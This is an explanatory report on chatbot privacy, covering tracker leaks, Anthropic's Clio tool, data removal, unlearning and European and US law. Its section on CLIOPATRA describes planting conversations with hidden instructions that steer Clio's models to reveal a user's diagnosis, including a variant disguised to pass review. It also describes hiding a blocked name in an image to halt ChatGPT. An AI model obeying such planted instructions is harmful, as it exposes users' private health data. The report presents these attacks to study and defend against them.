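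The researchers used a modified browser to see how the scripts got this information. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, where every tracker on the page could read it. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, Microsoft's Clarity tool read the prompt from the text box. Clarity offers session replay, which reconstructs what a visitor saw and did on a page. All nine general-purpose platforms in this part of the study sent the title when the user returned to an older conversation, and three sent nothing until then. A test limited to entering one prompt would therefore miss some of the sharing.

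*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) ran that shorter kind of test on 20 popular chatbots in April 2026, using the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Clarity. The table compares the two studies' results for six large developers.

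| Chatbot | Jazlan and colleagues, April 2026 | Bekos and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sent a conversation identifier to an outside company | Sent titles to Meta and the email address to Google |
| Grok | Sent a conversation identifier | Sent titles to Google |
| Claude | Sent the user's name, email address and a keyword from the prompt to Intercom, a customer-support service | Not among the platforms that sent titles or prompts |
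| Microsoft Copilot | Sent the conversation's web address | Not among them |
| Gemini | Contacted only Google's own domains, and sent the page title to Google Analytics | Not among them |
| Meta AI | Contacted only Meta's own domains | Not among them |

A conversation identifier does not reveal what the user wrote, but it lets the recipient recognise the same chat again. OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers that collected titles in ChatGPT and Grok before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper. The two results for Claude may differ because Anthropic changed something between the tests, or because Bekos and colleagues looked for whole titles while Jazlan and colleagues also looked for single words. The clean results for Gemini and Meta AI are weaker evidence of privacy than they appear, because neither study counts data that a company sends to itself as a leak to a third party, and Google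 and Meta run two of the largest advertising businesses on the web.

Jazlan and colleagues compared the traffic with the companies' privacy policies. All 20 policies disclosed that the company might collect or use data for purposes such as analytics or advertising. Anthropic named a broad range of recipients for Claude and described the data it shared with them, so a careful reader could have learned about the sharing. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark also named some recipients but left out Clarity, which was receiving the conversations themselves. Bekos and colleagues found that several platforms promised not to share data for targeted advertising while advertising scripts on their pages were collecting conversation titles or prompts. The researchers think the companies may not have realised how much these scripts collect when a page's title comes from a private conversation. TheLawGPT fixed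 its tracker's settings after they warned it, which fits this explanation.

Jazlan and colleagues found no content or user identity going to third parties in any private chat they tested, although the notices users see mostly cover storage, training and personalization and don't present the mode as protection from tracking. Bekos and colleagues say that blocking tracking scripts in the browser would also prevent this sharing. Opting out of training is a separate control, and neither team tested whether it affects trackers.

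Each study covers a few sessions on free accounts at one point in time, and trackers change often. Neither covers mobile apps. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so someone who declines them might be tracked less.

### Shared chats in search results

In July 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link began to appear in Google results. When creating a link, users could tick a box that let search engines find the chat. The magazine *Fast Company* found about 4,500 such chats, some of them about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days. The feature had worked as labelled, but many users apparently hadn't understood that anyone would be able to find a link meant for a friend by searching.

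The Grok conversations that search engines indexed are a clearer failure of disclosure. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that pressing Grok's share button created a web page that search engines could index, and that xAI did not warn users about this.

### How Clio summarizes conversations

Developers also study conversations to learn how people use their products. Anthropic does this with a tool that it introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now calls Anthropic Insights. The tool is meant to let staff see what large numbers of users are doing without reading individual chats.

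Clio first has a small Claude model answer a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and tells it to leave out identifying details. Other software then converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar meanings. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or users. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model rates each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy, and Clio removes those that score below 3.

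Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the company's testing has validated that Clio's outputs "contain no identifiable private information". The 2024 test behind this statement covered 5,000 conversations and found no private data in any of the groups.

More people now see these outputs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes letting researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked every description of a group of conversations before sharing it. Anthropic then published the descriptions.

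### An attack on Clio and an outside audit

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an attacker could use planted conversations to get private information out of a system like Clio. Suppose Dorota has asked Claude about her Parkinson's disease, and the attacker knows her age, her sex and that her hands shake. If Clio requires at least 50 conversations in a group, the attacker submits a similar medical question 49 times. Hidden instructions in the question tell the first model to keep the wording intact and the later model to name the disease in its description.

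If Clio puts Dorota's conversation in the same group, the group has 50 members and Clio keeps it, so its description may reveal her diagnosis. If Clio puts her conversation elsewhere, the group has only 49 members and Clio removes it. Removing small groups is meant to protect Dorota, but it also lets the attacker tell when the attack has worked, so the attacker seldom sees a misleading answer.

The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, with real chats from a public dataset and artificial medical conversations as targets. Using Claude models and 1,000 public chats, they identified the target's disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for a language model given only the target's age, sex and one symptom. When the attacker answered only if a description matched the target, it answered in 17 per cent of cases and was right every time. With 100,000 chats and an attacker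 who knew five symptoms, this fell to 2 per cent, again without errors. The model that checks for privacy problems flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an outside audit with a more favourable result. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from descriptions Anthropic was about to publish. They identified no one, but they did link one group of users to a popular open-source software project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

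The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions, as a member of the public would, while Annamalai and colleagues assumed that the attacker could plant conversations before Clio ran. Anthropic judged this too difficult to be a serious risk. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what Anthropic was studying. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review.

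Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best argument. Suppose a study draws one conversation in a thousand. An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and could not raise the one-in-a-thousand chance that Dorota's own conversation was included. Human review is a weaker barrier. Annamalai and colleagues made a version of the attack whose output looks like a harmless request for a paper on COVID-19 and some disease. With Claude models, it still revealed the diagnosis in a quarter of cases when the attacker knew five symptoms.

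Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside studies create a new kind of attacker, because a participating researcher, or someone close to one, may know the design in advance. They add that malicious users already send AI services very large numbers of automated conversations. Anthropic addresses part of this risk by reviewing each study's design and running the queries itself. For now, an ordinary Claude user is very unlikely to be exposed this way. But Anthropic's statement that the outputs contain no identifiable information is based on tests in which nobody had planted conversations, so it does not guarantee that future outputs will contain none.

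Differential privacy could provide a mathematical guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on URANIA, a system similar to Clio that adds random noise to the results. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48 per cent of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. An ε of 25 is so high that the guarantee is almost meaningless, so the improvement came from the noise's practical effect. URANIA also misses more of the topics people discuss than Clio does, and Anthropic built Clio to find those topics.

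## Can a person have their data removed from a model or corrected?

Suppose ChatGPT gives one of Dorota's customers an answer that identifies her as a piano tuner in Aldermouth, includes her correct mobile number and falsely says she went bankrupt in 2019. Claude gives another customer much the same answer, and Dorota wants both chatbots to stop giving these answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a procedure for such requests, but nearly 70 per cent of the people who tried Staufer and Morehouse's audit tool had questions about making one, most often about how to submit it.

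### Asking OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, Dorota can apply through the company's Privacy Portal without an account. She has to list the details that appeared, link to the chats, prove her identity, and explain why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. She may have trouble providing the link because the chat is in her customer's account. If she asks ChatGPT the question herself, she may get a different answer or a refusal.

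OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers her role in public life, how old and how sensitive the information is, and what harm it does her. OpenAI could decide either way on her phone number. She is a private individual, which favors removal, but OpenAI is more likely to keep information tied to someone's profession, and it considers helping users assess professional services to be in the public interest.

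The bankruptcy would also matter to customers if it had happened, so she has to show that it didn't. OpenAI judges accuracy from what the applicant sends and says it cannot investigate disputed facts. A court decision would help, but courts don't issue decisions about bankruptcies that never happened. Her best evidence may be an official search of the insolvency register that finds no entry for her.

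OpenAI may decline if it has a lawful reason, and Dorota can then complain to her data protection regulator. If OpenAI agrees, it stops the details from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The church's PDF stays online, and search engines still list it.

Anthropic asks for Dorota's name and email address, the prompt, a screenshot or description of the answer, and any web addresses that Claude cited. A screenshot is easier to get from a customer than a link. Anthropic considers each request under local law and may decline it, for example if there is a public interest in keeping the information available. It doesn't list the factors it weighs, so Dorota would find it harder to argue her case or predict the result.

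Search engines have handled similar requests since a European court ruling in 2014, and their record gives some idea of what to expect. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites figures from Google, which receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from results for a person's name. Google approves 48 to 97 per cent of requests in sensitive categories such as home addresses, but only 3 to 34 per cent in categories such as professional information. OpenAI gives no approval rates on its page about removal requests.

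### Finding one person in the training data

Anthropic says it has limited ability to find the data about someone who makes a request, because it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals. This is a fair description of a huge collection of text with no index of people, but a company can still search the text for a string of characters, as OpenAI has done.

The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in Europe, describes one such case. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland. In November 2024, OpenAI said that it had no index of individuals but could search for a verified identifier such as an email address. It had searched for this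 person's email address and found no instances. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The Irish regulator closed the case after the complainant did not reply to its last message.

The same kind of search would suit Dorota's mobile number, because eleven digits are easy to look for. It would miss the forum posts where she mentions her trade and her illness but not her name. Searching for the concert programme itself might also fail. Lokke Moerel, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that a training set is unlikely to contain a PDF in its original form, although it may well contain the text. A developer could then truthfully tell Dorota that it had not found the document, even if it had trained on her number.

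Researchers at three American universities asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for all the data about themselves that the companies had used to develop AI models (UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy, 2024). None of the responses addressed the training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

Critics object that developers rely on a limitation they created themselves. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that a company can clearly keep records of the training data it used. Article 11 of the GDPR partly supports the developers, because it does not require a company to keep extra personal data just to identify people. But in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI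 models*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns companies not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They have to show that they cannot identify the person, and they have to let the person supply more information.

Moerel replies that traceable records of personal data would make it easier to re-identify people whose details the developer had tried to remove. This is a good argument against indexing everyone in the training data, but a much weaker one against searching for one phone number that its owner has supplied. Anthropic's page does not offer such a search.

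### What "removal" can mean

A developer that agrees to remove Dorota's number could do any of four things.

| Action | What stays in the present model's weights | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the number from future training sets | Everything | Cheap for a known string, but helps only when a new model replaces the old one |
| Block the number in answers | Everything | Cheap and quick, but covers only products that have the block |
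| Edit the model, or have it unlearn the number | Possibly a good deal, and nobody can be sure how much | Much cheaper than retraining, but may damage other knowledge |
| Retrain from scratch without the number | The old model is replaced, and the deleted text has no influence on the new one | Months of computing for a large model |

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes away the influence of training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its answers. People who use OpenAI's form are requesting suppression. In the Irish case, the company promised to filter later training runs, which amounts to removal, but only from models it had not yet trained.

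Filtering future training sets takes little extra work, because developers train new models anyway. But the developer has to keep the number on a list, or its crawler may collect the number again.

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", a phrase Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks, but it may not stop a model from producing what was removed. A model trained without any pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something very like him, because it generalizes from other material. And if a developer deleted only the church's programme, the new model could still learn Dorota's number from a directory site. If thousands of people made requests, a developer could handle them in batches but would still have to retrain the same model many times. Moerel puts the expected training time for one large research model at three to four months.

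Some methods reduce the amount of retraining needed by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate component on each. To delete a page, the developer retrains only the component that was trained on it. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, but the developer has to plan for it before training begins.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods change an existing model instead. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. A common form of unlearning tries to make

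L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

as small as possible. L(keep) is the loss on text the model should still handle well, and L(forget) is the loss on the text it should forget. Because of the minus sign, training now pushes the model to predict Dorota's number badly. The factor λ sets how hard it pushes. If λ is too small, the model still gives the number, and if it is too large, the model may lose other things it learned about piano tuners or phone numbers. Other methods look for the parts of the network that contribute most to recalling a fact, and alter only those.

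The usual test is to ask the model for the forgotten information. A wrong answer or a refusal suggests that the removal worked, but the model may still hold the information in a form that the question doesn't reach. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the internal representations of the original and unlearned models and finds that a model can appear to have forgotten data it still holds. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that later fine-tuning can make private facts accessible again, but adds that a low recovery rate does not prove that the information is still intact inside the model.

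### Forgotten facts that come back

Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which engineers call quantization. With four bits per weight, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values within its scale. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if unlearning changes a weight by less than half the distance between two values, the change often disappears in the rounding.

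Unlearning tends to make very small changes to a very large number of weights, and compressing the model afterwards can erase those changes by rounding the weights. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the typical change at about 0.000001 and the rounding step at about 0.00084. If the weights are spread evenly across the steps, only about one in 840 would round to a different value after unlearning, so the compressed model would be almost the same as one that had never undergone it. The paper cites earlier work in which four-bit compression restored up to 83 per cent of the forgotten knowledge, and *QUAIL* reports more than 80 per cent in some settings. Knowledge from ordinary training survives compression much better. Staufer found hardly any difference between full-precision and four-bit models in how well they recalled facts about people.

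Newer methods make larger or better-placed changes to the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports much more durable forgetting with a method that accounts for later compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another method on news articles and books. After four-bit compression, word-for-word recall of the news text rose by 4.7 points to 5.8, which is still low. But the model's score on questions about the same news rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, so some of the knowledge came back. On the books, word-for-word recall hardly changed, and the score on questions fell by 5.4 points to 25.5.

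These results matter most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and compress. An outsider can't compress ChatGPT, but its developer might do so to save money. If the developer tested the unlearning only on the full-precision version, compression could undo it without the developer noticing. Even when unlearning lasts, deleting some people's addresses can make a model reveal other people's.

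### Which facts does a model hold about someone?

To unlearn Dorota's data, a developer first needs a list of what the model associates with her. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to help produce such lists. It covers 243 kinds of fact about people from the public database Wikidata, such as occupation, spouse and blood type. It includes more than 5,000 sentence templates for testing models on them.

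To test whether a model knows Dorota's occupation, the method fills a template such as "Dorota Wilk's occupation is …" with the true answer and then with 100 alternatives, such as "nurse" and "carpenter". It measures how probable the model finds each sentence and counts the fact as memorized if the true answer ranks first. A raw ranking would favour common occupations, and it would reward the model for guessing from the sound of a name. Staufer therefore adjusts each score in two ways, using a generic person and scrambled versions of the name, such as "Atorod Wilk". With the setting he chose, the terms for the generic person cancel, and the score for a value v becomes

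s(v) = average surprise at v after the scrambled names − surprise at v after the real name

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability. A high score means the real name makes the value more likely than similar-looking names do.

Staufer tested 15 open models on five basic facts about 200 people in Wikidata, half of them well known and half less so. The table shows the average share of phrasings in which the true answer came first.

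| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no memorized facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

The results depend heavily on how strictly one counts successes. If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the facts about the well-known people. Staufer suggests that this looser count may be closer to the legal question of whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably likely means. But it also gives the model eleven chances to succeed by luck.

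Even the lesser-known people have entries in Wikidata, so the rates for someone like Dorota are probably lower. Some of the five facts, such as citizenship and sex, are also easy to guess from a name, and scrambling the letters removes only part of that clue. The method needs the model's probabilities, which commercial chatbots rarely show, though researchers can sometimes reconstruct them. It can also check only an answer that someone supplies, so Dorota could test whether a model has her date of birth, but she would not have found the bankruptcy unless she already knew to look for it.

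### The man whom ChatGPT called a murderer

False statements are a harder case, because there may be no source to delete. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly stated that he has three sons and comes from Trondheim. In a complaint to Norway's regulator, noyb (2025) wrote that the age gap between the boys in the story was eerily similar to the real one.

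Nobody has established where the correct details came from. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so the model could have produced it from a Norwegian name alone, but it is unlikely to have also got the number and sex of his children right by chance. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and, according to noyb, received a template answer.

The complaint relies on the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. It seeks a fine against OpenAI and an order from the regulator requiring the company to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. OpenAI told The Decoder that it was reviewing the case and working on ways to reduce such errors.

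By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and it had stopped repeating the story. Noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this may only hide the false information, which could remain in the system. That is plausible if OpenAI trained on the chat in which the story appeared. But a model can produce such a story without having stored it, by continuing a sentence about an unfamiliar name with text that resembles news reports. In that case, the useful remedy would be to train the model to say that it doesn't know who Holmen is.

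The complaint was still pending 20 months after it was filed, according to noyb's case page. noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office has no real control over the model and that Norway's regulator should decide the case, but by June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead.

An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. *Ghosts in the algorithm*, an IAPP article by the law professor Théodore Christakis, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not do so because the public has a right to information about a public figure. That complaint also went to Ireland and was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

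### Names that stopped ChatGPT

OpenAI has blocked some names completely. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that by late 2024 ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error whenever his name came up. The same happened with four other names, including the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. ChatGPT had generated a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, who said that OpenAI had never contacted him about it.

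The block was a fixed rule outside the model. It didn't apply to OpenAI's API, so a chatbot that another company built on the same model could still have produced the false story about Hood.

A rule that matches a name also affects everyone who shares it. ChatGPT stopped at "David Mayer" too, until OpenAI removed that block and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. While the block lasted, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that someone could also misuse the block by hiding the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website's owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

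On its current form, OpenAI asks whether the unwanted detail is a name, email address, phone number or web address, which suggests that it can now block more narrowly. A block on Dorota's phone number would affect almost nobody else. Her bankruptcy is harder to block, because a filter would have to recognise the many ways of wording it without suppressing true statements about another Dorota Wilk.

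### Should the right to erasure reach the model?

Several lawyers want people's rights to apply to a system's inputs and outputs, as does the Hamburg DPA (2024), a German regulator that holds that models store no personal data. Moerel argues, mainly on practical grounds, that the harm occurs when a chatbot tells somebody something, and that a block can stop this without retraining the model. Deleting text from the training set does not change an existing model and may not change the next one. She thinks telling people they have rights over training data leads them to send requests that companies will routinely refuse. Christakis adds that courts took a similar approach to search engines, ordering them to remove results after a request.

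People who think these rights should apply to the model itself object that blocking an output leaves the data in the model. noyb argues that the GDPR applies equally to data a company holds internally and data it shares. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people whose data a model has memorized may have a right to have it erased from the model. The ICO also doubts that output filters are enough. It expects companies to be able to act on the training data and, where a model contains personal data, on the model too. In its consultation, developers said retraining was impractical, but the ICO received no clear, verifiable evidence of measures that would let people exercise their rights. Civil society groups responded that a model that cannot respect these rights is unlawful.

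*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company must honour a person's objection to the use of their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and that difficulty removing the data from a trained model does not count as such grounds. But a company can have other grounds, such as the public's interest in information about a politician.

The output-only position is most convincing when one company runs both the model and the product, because it can apply a block everywhere people use the model. It is much less convincing for open models, because anyone can run the published weights without the filter. Blocking Dorota's number on the developer's own website does nothing about those copies. The difficulty with the opposite position is that no one can yet reliably confirm that information is gone from a model unless the model is retrained. If a regulator ordered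 a developer to erase her number from the weights now, the developer could prove compliance only by training a new model or withdrawing the old one. Either would be hard to justify for a single phone number when the developer could block it at once and leave it out of the next training run.

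## What do laws and regulators require developers to show?

A developer that says it filters personal information does not normally have to prove this to an individual, but it may have to prove it to a regulator, depending on the law that applies. Some laws require disclosure, which means the developer has to describe what it did. Others in effect require testing, where the developer tries to make its safeguards fail and records what happens. A few require results, so a developer can complete all the disclosures and tests and still break the law if the protection isn't good enough.

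| Law | Disclosure | Testing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, when a developer says its model is anonymous | To the regulator | Yes, in practice | The chance of getting personal data out must be insignificant |
| GDPR, when a developer relies on legitimate interests | To the regulator and the people concerned | No fixed tests | People's interests must not outweigh the developer's |
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | To the public | No | No |
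| California's AB 2013 | To the public | No | No |
| US ban on deceptive claims | No general duty | Evidence for the claims a company chooses to make | The claims must not mislead |
| Canadian privacy laws | To the public | No fixed tests | Valid consent and an appropriate purpose, among other things |

### Is a trained model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, Dorota has no right to have her number erased from it, so developers have a strong reason to say that their models are anonymous.

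The Hamburg data protection authority sided with developers in a July 2024 discussion paper, concluding that storing a language model does not involve processing personal data. It argued that a model's weights record relationships between tokens, which are only fragments of words, and that these carry no information about a particular person. It also argued that an output matching a real person may be a coincidence, and that extracting training text can take more effort than the law treats as reasonable. Training must still comply with the GDPR, but in Hamburg's view a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

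Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, rejected this as a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. It calls for a case-by-case assessment. The opinion is not a law, but if a national regulator doesn't follow it, other regulators or the European Commission can ask the EDPB for a binding decision.

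The extraction tests on open models support the EDPB's view, because splitting a phone number into tokens did not stop a model from reproducing the full number. Hamburg is right that a matching output alone doesn't prove that a model stored anything. That is a good reason to examine each model, but it doesn't show that all models are anonymous.

### The test of an insignificant likelihood

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

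The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but it says the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. If a model was trained on data about 100 million people and an attacker could extract the details of only one in 100,000 of them, 1,000 people would still be exposed, and on this wording the model would not be anonymous.

In another way, the test is more lenient than asking whether a model has memorized something. Some of the memorized passages that Cooper and colleagues studied would take thousands of years to extract. Nobody is reasonably likely to do that, so such a passage alone might not prevent the model from being anonymous.

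What developers have to show can also depend on who has access to the model. The EDPB says regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model that only a company's employees can use and one open to an unknown number of people. It says regulators should also consider direct access to the model, so an output filter does little to help a developer that has published the model's weights.

The EDPB says a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data. Its examples are a model that imitates someone's voice and one designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. On a strict reading, the second example could include general chatbots. OpenAI, for instance, instructs its models to provide ordinary public information about public figures, and a model without web search can do so only from its training.

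### What a regulator can ask to see

The EDPB lists attacks that a developer might test its model against:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, which tries to work out a characteristic of someone in the training data
- regurgitation, where the model repeats its training data
- exfiltration, where an attacker gets data out of the model
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work backwards from the model to the data it learned from

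It warns that a model that withstands these tests has shown resistance only to the attacks tested.

Regulators should also ask for documents, including any assessment of the risks to people's rights, the advice of the company's data protection officer, and the safeguards used for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses. The documents should also give the ratio of training data to model parameters and report who tested the model, when and how, and what they found. They would contain far more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic puts in a system card. For example, a regulator could see the recall of a filter that is described publicly only as "advanced".

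A developer that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) states that "a mere assertion of anonymity" does not exempt a model from the GDPR. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle without first extracting personal data from the model.

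If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A company that builds on someone else's model should also make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law in training, especially if a court or regulator has already found a breach. The EDPB comes closest to Hamburg's position when it accepts that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the model really is anonymous.

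### How safeguards count towards legitimate interests

A developer whose model is not anonymous needs a legal basis for using the personal data, and a developer whose model is anonymous still needs one for training it. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis for which the EDPB sets out three steps. First, the developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, such as building a chatbot. Second, the developer must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. Third, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the developer's interest.

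People's reasonable expectations matter in the last step. The EDPB suggests asking whether the data was public, where the developer got it, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether they know the data is online. Dorota's number was public, which helps the developer. But the church put it online, she has no relationship with OpenAI, and she may not know the PDF exists.

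If the balance is against a developer, it can add safeguards to tip it back. The EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones
- leaving out especially sensitive sites, and sites that object to scraping
- waiting between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object
- letting people opt out without giving a reason, or have data erased when the law does not require it
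- letting people report memorized data and explain how to reproduce it
- filtering the model's outputs

A safeguard counts in a developer's favor only if the law does not already require it. The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, so basic filtering needed to meet that requirement does not count. The EDPB sets no minimum recall for a filter, so one regulator might accept a filter that another considers too weak, and neither has to publish the figure on which it based its decision.

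### Public summaries in Europe and California

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using the Commission's template. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 show that a provider can complete the template without explaining how it filters personal information.

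Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider therefore risks a fine if it publishes no summary or gives the Commission misleading information. But the summary duty sets no standard for filtering, so a provider that honestly described a poor filter would meet it.

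California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. They must state whether the datasets include personal information, and whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. The European template has no direct question about personal information.

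OpenAI satisfies the law by saying that some of its training data may still include personal information, even though it doesn't say how much. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws, such as California's ban on unfair business practices.

The question also covers less than it seems to, because AB 2013 takes its definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law, which excludes much publicly available information. If Dorota lived in California and had given the church her number without restricting who could see it, the number might not count as personal information. A developer could then train on it and truthfully leave it out of its answer.

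### Deceptive claims in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. OpenAI would therefore need evidence for its statement that Privacy Filter outperformed industry leaders, but would need very little for a statement that it takes steps to reduce personal information. The ban gives companies a reason to promise less, which may be one cause of the vague wording in their documents.

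The FTC used this power against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum implied that it would apply face recognition only if users turned it on, but for most users the feature was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology, and it kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models and algorithms it had built from users' photos or videos.

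Everalbum's case shows that a regulator can order a company to delete its model over a false privacy promise. Such an order is less likely for a large language model, because one group of users' data would be a tiny part of the training set and deleting the model would affect everyone who relied on it. The law also protects consumers whom a company has misled, so a ChatGPT user who opted out of training and later found that OpenAI had trained on their chats anyway would have a much clearer complaint than Dorota, who never read any of OpenAI's promises.

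### Italy's fine and the court that annulled it

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the Garante's finding that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Tribunale di Roma's 2026 judgment describes the charge more narrowly, as a failure to prove that OpenAI had identified a legal basis before it started. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a data breach in March 2023, leaving gaps in its privacy policy, having no age checks, and not carrying out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. None of these charges concerned how well a filter or refusal worked.

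The Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the ruling depended almost entirely on one procedural point. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company in a cross-border case deals chiefly with the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court held that the Garante lost jurisdiction when OpenAI established an Irish subsidiary in 2024.

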